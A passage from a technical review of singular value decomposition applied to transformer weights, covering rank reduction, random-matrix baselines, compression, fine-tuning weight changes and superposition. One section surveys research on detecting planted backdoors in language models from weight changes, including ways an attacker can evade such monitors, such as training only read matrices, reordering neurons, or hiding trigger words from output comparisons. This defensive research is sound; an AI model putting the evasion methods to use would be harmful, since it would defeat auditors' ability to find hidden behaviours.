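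In DINO and several other models, however, the similarity rose again in the last few layers. SimMIM, which learns to fill in missing patches, also showed this rise, but lost it after training on image classification. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in a patch depends on similar patches nearby, whereas classification draws on different parts of the scene.

Weighting by gain assumes that high-gain pairs matter most. That assumption often fails in Pythia but may be more reasonable in vision models. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that in a vision transformer trained on labelled images, a few top singular pairs account for most of the interaction between queries and keys.

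### The missing comparison

Only the toy model allowed a direct comparison between singular vectors and features. In Pythia and GPT-2, the researchers observed that a few singular terms dominate the score, which alignment predicts but other causes could also explain. For example, the head that attends from a to either b or c has only one singular term, so its score is as concentrated as possible, but its right singular vector is 45 degrees from both b and c. Franco and colleagues also acknowledge that some singular vectors may align with directions that are overrepresented among the features, rather than with any single feature. If a head has more relevant features than dimensions, some features must share a singular pair.

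Interventions show that heads use these directions, and descriptions show that many of the directions respond to something recognisable. Neither kind of evidence would reveal a tilt of 37 degrees, because a whitened direction still responds to its feature and removing it still affects attention. A stronger test would find features in a language model without using SVD and measure their angles to the singular vectors. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* could be a starting point, because it uses a different method to find the query-key subspaces for semantic categories and for binding, the linking of items that belong together in a text.

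## Deleting small singular values: noise or information

In Pythia's attention heads, some of the largest contributions to attention came from directions with very small gains. Researchers who deleted such directions from other matrices reached conflicting conclusions. One group deleted most of the low-gain directions from selected layers, found that the models answered questions more accurately, and described the deleted part as noise. Another found that training had shaped the directions with the very smallest gains, and that deleting these did more harm than deleting those with mid-sized gains.

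### Better answers from a simpler matrix

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which replaces a weight matrix with its closest rank-k approximation, without further training. Each edit requires choosing the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of the rank to keep. For each model and task, the researchers searched for the edit with the best accuracy on 20% of the data, then measured its accuracy on the other 80%.

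They tested RoBERTa (a relative of BERT), the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and Llama 2 7B. These are six of their eight tasks:

| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 17.3% → 19.3% | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 87.5% → 93.7% | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1% → 41.8% | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |
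| Questions from Wikidata | 28.0% → 30.7% | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.2% → 56.2% | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
| HotPotQA (long answers) | 6.1% → 6.7% | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |

On CounterFact, removing most of the rank of GPT-J's attention matrices had little effect on performance. Reducing an MLP matrix's rank hurt performance in the early layers but improved it from around layer 20, most clearly for the input matrix. The researchers therefore searched only the MLPs in most later experiments. Some of the best edits deleted about 99% of a matrix's directions. Combining edits to several layers raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact further, to 29.2%.

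The gains are unlikely to be flukes, because the test questions were separate from those used in the search. But the search picks the best edit for each task, so the results show only that some low-gain directions in some layers hurt performance on some tasks. Those directions were still of some use for ordinary text. Editing an MLP input matrix raised GPT-J's perplexity on its own training data from 4.8 to 5.0, and editing an output matrix raised it to 4.9.

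The largest gain in the table, GPT-J's 26.6 points on gender, may not reflect better knowledge either. Its loss on that task worsened from 3.86 to 4.20. When there are only two possible answers, removing a constant preference for one of them can be enough to raise accuracy. Suppose each biography moves the model's score one point towards the correct answer, but the model always adds two points to "male". It will answer "male" every time. Without those two points it would always be right, although it would have learned nothing new about biographies.

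### What the deleted directions held

CounterFact is more informative because the model has to produce the answer itself. GPT-J's training data is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how often it mentioned the subject and the answer together. The facts LASER recovered were mostly rare in that data. Among questions GPT-J already got right, the share where it also got every paraphrase right rose by about 24.8 percentage points.

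Before the edit, GPT-J had often answered the recovered questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". To find out why, the researchers reversed LASER by keeping only the low-gain directions. The model then gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggested that the two parts of the matrix push the model towards different answers, and that it produces a common word when both are present.

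For example, suppose the high-gain part contributes 3 points to "French", 0 to "German" and 2 to "the", while the low-gain part contributes 0, 3 and 2 to the same words. The totals are 3, 3 and 4, so "the" scores highest, even though it doesn't score highest in either part. Deleting the low-gain part gives "French" the highest score.

If this is right, "noise" is a misleading name for the deleted part, since it contains enough information to choose the right kind of answer. But the rest of the network was still running in the reverse experiment, so the right kind of answer could have come from other layers. Setting the whole matrix to zero would show how much the low-gain directions contribute. It would also be a useful baseline for the most extreme edits, which may work partly by switching off most of an unhelpful MLP.

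### The spectrum of random weights

In *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared each trained matrix with a random one. Because training starts from random weights, they treated the differences as signs of learning. A revised version appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Small Singular Values Matter*.

Their baseline was the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the distribution of singular values in a large random matrix. Suppose a matrix has n rows and m columns, with n at least as large as m, and its entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Nearly all of its singular values then lie between

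σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m)

Each column has a length of about σ√n. If the columns were exactly orthogonal, every gain would equal that length. Random columns overlap slightly, which spreads the gains by about σ√m on either side of it.

BERT's MLP input matrix has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. If its entries were random with standard deviation σ = 1/√768, or about 0.036, its singular values would fall roughly between 1 and 3. A singular value of 0.4 would therefore be as hard to attribute to chance as one of 4. For a square 768 × 768 matrix with the same σ, the range is 0 to 2, so no singular value is too small to be random, and any sign of learning among the smallest ones has to come from their singular vectors.

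Something learned can also be hidden among the gains between the edges. Suppose training adds a single pattern with gain s to that square random matrix. In the limit of large matrices, the pattern produces a separate singular value, equal to s + 1/s, only if s is greater than 1. A pattern with a gain of 2 produces a singular value of 2.5, with singular vectors about 30 degrees from the pattern's true directions. A pattern with a gain of 0.8 produces no separate singular value.

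Noise thus adds many small gains to the spectrum and inflates the large ones. Staats et al. (2024), in *Boundary Between Noise and Information Applied to Filtering Neural Network Weight Matrices*, corrected both effects by removing small singular values and shrinking large ones. This significantly improved generalisation in networks trained on partly wrong labels, which suggests that many low-gain directions were worth deleting, at least in those networks.

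### Signs of learning at both ends

In BERT and Llama 3.1 8B, the query matrices had many gains far above the random range, while the attention output matrices had few. BERT's first-layer MLP input matrix had outliers both above and below the range. Not every departure from the law comes from learning a feature. Staats and colleagues attributed the shape of the spectrum in Llama's attention output matrices mainly to regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

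They also measured how far the entries of each trained singular vector departed from a normal distribution, which the entries of a random matrix's singular vectors follow. In an attention output matrix from Llama's block 20, the vectors with the largest and smallest gains both departed clearly from it. In BERT's MLP input matrices, the largest departures were among the vectors with the smallest gains.

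This test can miss learned directions because it depends on the coordinates. If we rotated the whole residual stream at random, as Elhage and colleagues' argument allows, the network would compute the same function, but nearly every read direction would have normally distributed entries. Training has probably changed a vector that fails the test, and may also have changed one that passes.

The next comparison does not have this problem. Staats and colleagues computed the activation covariance of the inputs to each BERT layer on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each read direction v, they found the largest overlap vᵀf with any eigenvector f of that covariance. In the first layer's MLP input matrix, this overlap exceeded 0.5 for directions at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. By my estimate, the largest overlap for a random direction in 768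 dimensions would be about 0.12. An overlap of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the directions are related but far from identical. *Small Singular Values Matter*, which also covers Pythia, reports considerable overlap wherever the weights depart from the random prediction.

In BERT's value and attention output matrices, the spectra were nearly random and the overlaps were small, so Staats and colleagues concluded that these matrices learn few features. That inference is risky because an attention head uses the two matrices only as a product. Suppose the value matrix is random and the output matrix is its transpose. Each has the spectrum of a random matrix, but together they copy what the head reads, because the product multiplies each of the value matrix's input singular vectors by a positive number. Decomposing the product would reveal this copying.

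### Deleting one tenth at a time

Deleting one singular direction had a negligible effect on BERT, so Staats and colleagues divided each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups, or deciles. They trained BERT to 73.6% accuracy on BoolQ, then deleted one decile from every matrix of a given type.

Deleting the largest singular values hurt most for every type of matrix. For the MLP input matrices, deleting the smallest also caused a large drop in accuracy, as the vector test had suggested. The key matrices also showed signs of learning in their smallest singular values, but deleting the smallest decile made little difference on BoolQ. It did reduce accuracy on another task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so a useful direction can look like noise if it is tested on only one benchmark.

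*Small Singular Values Matter* gives stronger evidence from language modelling. Deleting the gains outside the random range, including the smallest ones, raised perplexity far more than deleting gains from the middle. These models had not been fine-tuned for a benchmark, so the smallest gains already mattered after pretraining.

The paper proposes a linear random-matrix model to explain how a low-gain direction can carry more information than a higher-gain one. Part of the explanation may be that a high-variance input direction can end up with a small gain yet still produce a large output, as in a deep linear network.

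The middle of the spectrum can also be useful, even though it looks random. When Staats and colleagues deleted larger parts of it, performance fell considerably. Later layers can learn to depend on the output of a random matrix, even if the matrix itself contains nothing learned. For example, a network can still learn when one of its matrices is frozen at its random starting values, but deleting that matrix's small and intermediate singular values afterward seriously harms performance.

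### Fine-tuning and the disagreement with LASER

Staats and colleagues tried to reconcile their results with LASER by changing the order of deletion and fine-tuning. This time they deleted the same decile of singular values from all of BERT's matrices except the embeddings. Deleting the smallest decile hardly changed the model's accuracy on BoolQ if they fine-tuned it afterward, but lowered it significantly if they had fine-tuned the model first. According to the published version, the smallest decile can be the third most important of the ten after fine-tuning.

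The first preprint concluded that fine-tuning works mainly through the smallest singular values. It used this to explain why Sharma and colleagues, who did not fine-tune their models, benefited from deleting these values, while Hsu and colleagues (2022), who fine-tuned first, found them important.

I think the experiment leaves open a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning repaired the damage. A model that loses its smallest singular values before fine-tuning can recover by training on thousands of examples, which isn't possible if they are deleted afterwards. The perplexity results favour this explanation because they show that deleting these values matters when the model has no chance to recover. The preprint had said that they may not be crucial during pretraining, so the published results change that part of the account.

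A cleaner experiment would be to fine-tune BERT, then restore the pretrained weights in only the lowest-gain directions instead of setting their gains to zero. A large drop in accuracy would mean that fine-tuning had stored something in those directions. Researchers can also decompose the change in weights, as in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, where deleting the low-gain directions of that change reduced reliance on misleading cues and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

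Apart from fine-tuning, the two studies also differ in how they chose what to delete. Sharma and colleagues searched for the most helpful edit, usually in one late MLP, and measured its effect on one task. Staats and colleagues deleted a fixed part of the spectrum from many layers at once. Even in GPT-J, deletion hurt performance in the early MLPs and helped in the late ones, so an edit that covers every layer could do harm overall while the best single edit helps. LASER also raises perplexity slightly, as one would expect if the deleted directions were useful for most text but unhelpful for some rare facts.

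The preprint goes further and suggests that the smallest gains may store the effects of alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Since such training can make a model worse at some tasks, deleting those gains might improve accuracy by undoing the training. This can't explain LASER's results in GPT-J, the model that improved most on CounterFact, because GPT-J had only been pretrained. The researchers also didn't delete small gains from an aligned model and check whether its behaviour changed. In their BoolQ experiment, they trained BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, which is very different from alignment training. The abstract of the published version does not repeat the claim about alignment.

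### Evidence from compression

Model compression is a broader test because the whole model is meant to stay accurate after directions are removed from many matrices. If low-gain directions were mostly noise, plain truncation, which deletes the smallest singular values, should work well. Activation-aware methods such as *LatentLLM* and *CARE* instead rescale each matrix to account for its typical inputs before truncating it. Plain truncation can wrongly discard directions like the low-gain ones that Staats and colleagues found to overlap with BERT's activations.

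A small error in one layer's output can still matter if later layers are sensitive to it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. To a first approximation, deleting term i changes the loss on one input by

−σᵢ(vᵢᵀx)(uᵢᵀg)

Plain truncation uses only the first factor, the gain. Activation-aware methods add the second, the size of the input. Methods that weight parameters by importance, such as Hsu and colleagues' method, use gradients to account for the loss. A direction with a gain of 0.4, an input of 10 and a sensitivity of 1 would change the loss by about 4, and one with a gain of 3, an input of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.1 would change it by only 0.3. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) combines both kinds of weighting.

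*SigmaScale* (Lavrinovics, Letizia and colleagues, 2026) learns the scaling instead of calculating it from a formula. It trains two sets of numbers that rescale the rows and columns of each weight matrix to reduce the error on real activations. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the method was competitive with other leading SVD methods on perplexity and on benchmarks that give the model no worked examples. The learned scaling also concentrated each spectrum in fewer directions, and matrices whose spectra became more concentrated tended to lose less in compression. How much the low-gain tail contains therefore depends partly on how one scales the inputs and outputs.

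Compressing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would be a natural way to test Staats and colleagues' suggestion, because the model has been through alignment training. The test would need to measure more than perplexity and general benchmarks, since a model could keep its scores on both and still become more likely to answer harmful requests. Activation-aware methods might miss this change if their sample text contained few harmful requests.

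Compressing one layer also changes the activations that the next one receives. *AA-SVD* (2026) points out that many activation-aware methods still optimise every layer for the original model's activations, which lets errors build up with depth. Its method accounts for the shifted inputs. The best amount to delete also varies between layers. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) learns which singular values to keep while the model's weights stay frozen, and can give layers very different ranks. LASER's search in GPT-J had already found that the same deletion that helped a late MLP damaged an early one.

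## Fine-tuned models: singular vectors of the weight change

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. To find what this changed, one can subtract the original weights W from the fine-tuned weights W′ and decompose the difference, ΔW = W′ − W. The singular values of ΔW rank directions by how much fine-tuning changed them, regardless of their original gains. This is more direct than comparing the singular vectors before and after, which is unreliable. When Miyashita made that comparison with Qwen's unembedding matrix, flipped signs and near-ties between singular values could have produced some of the differences.

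### Decomposing the difference

Suppose W = [[10, 0], [0, 5]], and fine-tuning adds a term with gain 1 that reads along (0.8, 0.6) and writes along (0.6, 0.8):

ΔW = [[0.48, 0.36], [0.64, 0.48]]

The fine-tuned matrix has gains of 10.53 and 5.43. Its singular vectors have turned by only 5 or 6 degrees, and neither write direction is within 40 degrees of the new one, (0.6, 0.8), so the SVD of the full matrix does not reveal the new term. The SVD of the difference does, because the difference has only one nonzero gain, and the singular vectors for that gain are exactly the new read and write directions.

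The weight change ΔW can also contain directions that W already had. If training raised W's first gain from 10 to 12, ΔW would have a gain of 2 along the same pair of directions. Lowering that gain from 10 to 8 would also give ΔW a gain of 2, but with the write direction reversed. Only a comparison with W shows whether training strengthened or weakened the pair.

Gradient descent can concentrate a new behaviour in a few directions. Training on one example changes a matrix by a multiple of gxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient at its output. If many examples share an unusual input, such as a secret password, their changes share a read direction and add up. In the extreme case, repeated training on a single input gives a change of rank one, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights*.

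Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative to full fine-tuning, limits the rank by design. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and ΔW has at most 16 nonzero gains.

### Monitoring planted behaviours

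Zhong and Raghunathan used the weight change to look for backdoors, which are behaviours that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary testing misses a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

In each layer, they decomposed the changes in the attention and MLP output matrices and kept the top 20 write directions of each. They then ran the model on ordinary conversations and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and any token's activation. The monitor flags a new conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's recorded range.

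After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic, a process called unlearning. For these models, the monitor had to flag questions about that topic.

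| What training did | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, full fine-tuning | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoors, poisoned human feedback | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Backdoors, LoRA (four models) | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, any of three triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.8% |
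| Unlearning hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearning harmful content in general | 89% | 95% | 0.9% |

Zhong and Raghunathan blamed the weak result for the three-trigger backdoor on two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70% of completed answers. Detection also depended on the training data. On an earlier set of fully fine-tuned models, which produced incoherent text, the monitor flagged between 38% and 82% of prompts on average, depending on the type of trigger.

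Subtracting the original weights was important. When the fine-tuned weights were decomposed without this subtraction, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt in two of the five models with poisoned feedback. In a third it flagged 6.7% of them, which is worse than chance because it also flagged 9.7% of ordinary conversations. Separating the change into directions helped too. A monitor that measured only the overall size of the change in activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts in these models, partly because safety training had also changed the activations.

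Editing activations along these directions can also change a model's behaviour. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged components from the activations of the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, it regained 77% of the test performance it had lost. To get this result, they had to narrow the normal ranges until 8.5% of ordinary conversations set off the monitor. The edit worked less well on the Harry Potter model, which mentioned the books again but attributed them to R. L. Stine.

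### Auditing released models

The same method can suggest what a company's fine-tuning emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised ten conversations from each end of the range in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. On 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The count identified the heaviest user but put the other two in the wrong order. All three models had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and about one in 1,000 examples in OLMo's public training data is of this kind. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of that data, yet no direction in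 OLMo had a political summary. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour.

This kind of audit can't identify a backdoor if none of the million conversations contains its trigger. The backdoor's direction may still be among the singular vectors, but no conversation would show what it does.

### Putting the change into words

Translating the directions into tokens, as Millidge and Black did for GPT-2, doesn't require a conversation that triggers the fine-tuned behavior. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried this on backdoors they had planted in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales. They ranked about 72,000 words by how strongly the top write directions of the weight change pointed to them, and combined the lists from different layers.

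With the unembedding matrix alone, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th. To account for later layers, the researchers first multiplied each direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final stream on average. With the best version of this matrix, the J++-lens, a whale word came first. The method put a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 versions of their backdoors. These rankings measure how readable the directions are, but an auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

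Comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text also ranked a whale word first. But when Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model to keep whale words improbable unless the trigger was present, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd in this comparison, while a whale word still ranked first in the analysis of the weights.

An attacker can also evade the weight method by training only the matrices that read the stream, which the method doesn't decompose, or by reordering an MLP's neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights. If the output matrix is the identity and two neurons swap places, the network computes the same function, but the weight difference is [[-1, 1], [1, -1]], which has a gain of 2. Zhong and Raghunathan noted that doing this would also evade their monitor, but that the size of the weight difference would reveal the reordering.

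Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. The method had seemed to detect a LoRA backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, because many refusal words appeared near the top of its list. But those words ranked just as high for the control, which always refused. The directions therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

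Some of the weight change reflects the original model more than the new training. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked all tokens by how strongly a weight change acts on them. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. An auditor therefore needs several clean fine-tunes to see which directions are unusual.

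The top directions can also miss most of the change. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fully fine-tuned the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 with a backdoor that replaced ".test" with ".invalid" in web addresses. In the median layer of three such models, the top 16 singular vectors accounted for only 15–19% of the squared size of the change in the MLP output matrix. Both endings showed up in these vectors in only 10 of 17 backdoored models.

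Bulut therefore added a list of how the whole weight change in the last MLP affects relevant tokens. A language model that read both lists flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, although it caught 41 of them when it read a comparison of the models' outputs. So a weight change confined to a few directions, as in LoRA, isn't necessarily easier to interpret.

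### Intruder dimensions

If a new term is large enough, it is visible in the full spectrum. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for such terms by decomposing W and W′ separately. They call a singular vector of W′ an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every singular vector of W is below a chosen threshold. Intruder dimensions can exist even when W's singular vectors span the whole space, because in 4,096 dimensions a vector spread evenly over all of W's singular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 to each.

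They checked the ten write directions with the largest gains in each matrix. LoRA produced intruders in RoBERTa at ranks up to 16 and in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256. A Llama model trained on mathematics with rank-2,048 LoRA had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even with a similarity threshold of 0.6 to 0.9, which makes it easier for a vector to count as an intruder.

*VeFA* (2025) objects that reordering neurons can change cosine similarities without the model forgetting anything, and proposes a definition based on subspaces. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder neurons, but nearly equal singular values could cause a similar problem. A vector that mixes five original directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.45 to each, so it would count as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5 even though it lies entirely within their span. A subspace test would not count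 it as an intruder. However, if the original write directions span the whole output space, as those of a full-rank square matrix do, no new direction can lie outside their span.

### Intruders and forgetting

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at predicting the kind of text it originally learned from. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and this forgetting was 0.97 in RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates and 0.59 in Llama 2 7B. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task.

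More aggressive training could increase both intruders and forgetting, so Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they multiplied the gain of the top intruder by λ and left the other terms alone. These are some of the results for λ = 0.5:

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |
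| RoBERTa, textual entailment | 1 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, code | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

Halving the intruders' singular values reduced forgetting every time, though it sometimes noticeably worsened performance on the new task. When the researchers instead shrank the singular value of a neighbouring vector from the original RoBERTa model, forgetting increased. This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models.

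Intruder dimensions can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, because full fine-tuning usually forgot more than LoRA despite having almost none. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each task added new intruder dimensions to the LoRA models, and these models forgot earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned one.

### How strong a change must be

Shuttleworth and colleagues explained intruders with a simple case, in which adding a random direction creates one if its gain exceeds the largest gain in W. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a more exact condition from W's spectrum. For a square matrix, a randomly oriented change needs a gain of about

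θ = 1/φ, where φ is the average of z/(z² − σᵢ²)

Here z is slightly larger than the top gain σ₁. For a random square matrix whose largest gain is 2, θ is 1, the threshold given earlier, which is half of what the simple case requires. Moving z from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ typically changed the threshold by a factor of a little over two.

The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of layers, but giving every layer the median measured threshold of its adapter did equally well. Unlike this baseline, the formula also predicts which layers will have intruders, and it does so before training. With rank-256 adapters, the share of layers with intruders ranged from 0% in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral.

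The threshold also explains why full fine-tuning produces so few intruders. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning spread the change over roughly 350 to 385 directions, and the largest new component was typically less than a hundredth of the size needed to become an intruder.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether crossing the threshold matters for forgetting by strengthening the adapter only in the Mistral layers they predicted would be above it. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 4.9 to 9,340. A change of the same total size in the other layers raised it only to 39. In Qwen and Llama, the damage differed between the two sets of layers by a factor of only about 1.5.

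They then limited the strength of Mistral's adapter in each layer according to its threshold, which cut the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without hurting performance on the new task. Reducing the adapter's strength by the same factor in every layer worked about as well, and halving the learning rate cut the rise to 1.12. The spectrum therefore helped in judging how strong an adapter Mistral could tolerate, but setting a separate limit for each layer added little.

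## More features than dimensions: where SVD fails and what competes with it

Fine-tuning may change a matrix along only a few directions, but a pretrained language model probably represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. It can fit them in through superposition, where features have directions that are not at right angles and so interfere with each other somewhat. SVD cannot list such features one by one, even when they are well defined.

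### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. As the columns of a matrix they are

W = [[1, -0.5, -0.5], [0, 0.87, -0.87]]

Each input coordinate gives the strength of one feature, and W turns the three strengths into a point in the plane. Multiplying W by its transpose gives

WWᵀ = [[1.5, 0], [0, 1.5]]

Both singular values are therefore √1.5, or about 1.22, and any two perpendicular unit vectors can serve as the write directions in a correct decomposition. If one of them is (1, 0), its read direction is (0.82, -0.41, -0.41), which contrasts the first feature with the other two. Turning that write direction by 30 degrees changes the read direction to (0.71, 0, -0.71), which contrasts the first feature with the third and ignores the second.

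Breaking the tie makes the singular vectors unique, apart from their signs, but doesn't align them both with features. If the three columns have lengths 3, 2 and 1, the gains become 3.24 and 1.87. The top write direction lies 11 degrees from the strongest feature. The second has to be perpendicular to the first, which puts it 41 degrees from the second-strongest feature and only 19 degrees from the weakest.

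In this example, one could read the features off the columns of W because each input coordinate stands for one feature. This doesn't work for a residual stream, whose coordinates have no such meaning.

Three features can work in two dimensions because of the nonlinear function that follows. Suppose the network recovers the strengths by multiplying by Wᵀ and applying ReLU. For the input (1, 0, 0), the multiplication gives (1, -0.5, -0.5), and ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, which restores the input exactly. When two features are present, the input (1, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0) after ReLU, so the network works well only if features rarely occur together. The SVD of W is the same with or without the ReLU.

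SVD also can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, which is a severe limit if a model has as many features as some researchers assume. An MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small has at most 768 singular directions, while the sparse autoencoders that Franco and colleagues used for the model's residual stream had 24,576 feature directions.

### Averages of related features

Defenders of SVD reply that a model may place related features close together, so a top singular vector could still capture a useful average of them. Suppose the features for "Tuesday" and "Friday" lie 20 degrees either side of the first axis. A matrix with these two features as its columns has gains of 1.33 and 0.48. Its top write direction is the first axis, which is the average of the two features, and its second is the difference between them.

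This is a fair description of the matrix, and it would explain why GPT-2's singular vectors could produce clearly themed word lists. But the top vector represents something like "weekday", and the network may have no separate feature for that. Deleting that vector to remove "Tuesday" would also remove most of "Friday".

The reply also depends on how many features one matrix handles. A model could have 100,000 features in its residual stream and an attention head that responds to only a few of them. Franco and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which a head's singular vectors match the pair of features it detects. An MLP matrix is a harder case because it connects to many more neurons.

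### Sparse autoencoders and detector-effector units

A sparse autoencoder looks for features in activations instead of weights, and its training penalises using many dictionary directions for one activation. If the three features in the plane occur one at a time, every activation lies along one of three rays, and a dictionary of those three directions can represent each activation with just one of them. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find features that SVD cannot.

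It can also find directions that are not features. Suppose the first two features often occur together. Their sum is (0.5, 0.87), a unit vector at 60 degrees, so adding that direction to the dictionary would let the autoencoder represent the pair with one direction instead of two. This would lower the penalty even though the network has only three features. The larger dictionary reconstructs the activations just as well, so good reconstruction does not rule out this error. Sparse autoencoders also require a large amount of text, and their directions do not show which weights produced them.

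In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) propose returning to the weights. They split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into singular terms, which they call detector-effector units. The read direction is the detector and the write direction is the effector. They then measure how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction, and report finding the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second model, such as sparse autoencoders.

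The speed is believable because decomposing all 24 MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on a few thousand tokens, whereas a sparse autoencoder typically trains on many millions.

Xue and Andrzejak also argue that their method is more faithful, because training a second model introduces approximation errors and SVD does not. The singular terms do add up exactly to the original matrix, but so do the terms from any other set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, b₂, …, because

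W = (Wb₁)b₁ᵀ + (Wb₂)b₂ᵀ + …

An exact decomposition therefore doesn't show that the singular vectors are the right directions to interpret. Measuring only a unit's direct contribution can also miss its effects through later layers. For example, the huge first-token vector in Llama 2 barely changes any token's score directly, but the model produces nonsense without it.

### Splitting the matrix into blocks

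A small change to SVD is to decompose parts of a matrix separately. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) cut the weight matrices of Gemma-2-2B into blocks of neighbouring columns and took the top singular vectors of each block. The MLP output matrix has 9,216 columns, which makes 18 blocks of 512. Taking two vectors from each block gives 36 write directions. Each one responds to only 512 neurons, and directions from different blocks need not be orthogonal.

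Manvi and Tajreen compared them with the singular vectors of the whole matrix by running the model on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. They measured the average share of the layer's squared output along each direction and subtracted the share along a random direction.

| Layer | MLP output, blocks | MLP output, whole matrix | Attention output, blocks | Attention output, whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
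| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

At layer 6, a direction from a block captured nearly seven times as much of the MLP's output as a singular vector of the whole matrix. This is weaker evidence against whole-matrix SVD than it appears, because the measure favours directions that overlap. Suppose a layer always writes along (1, 0). The orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) capture all and none of its output, an average share of 0.5. Two copies of (1, 0) have an average share of 1, although the second copy captures nothing new.

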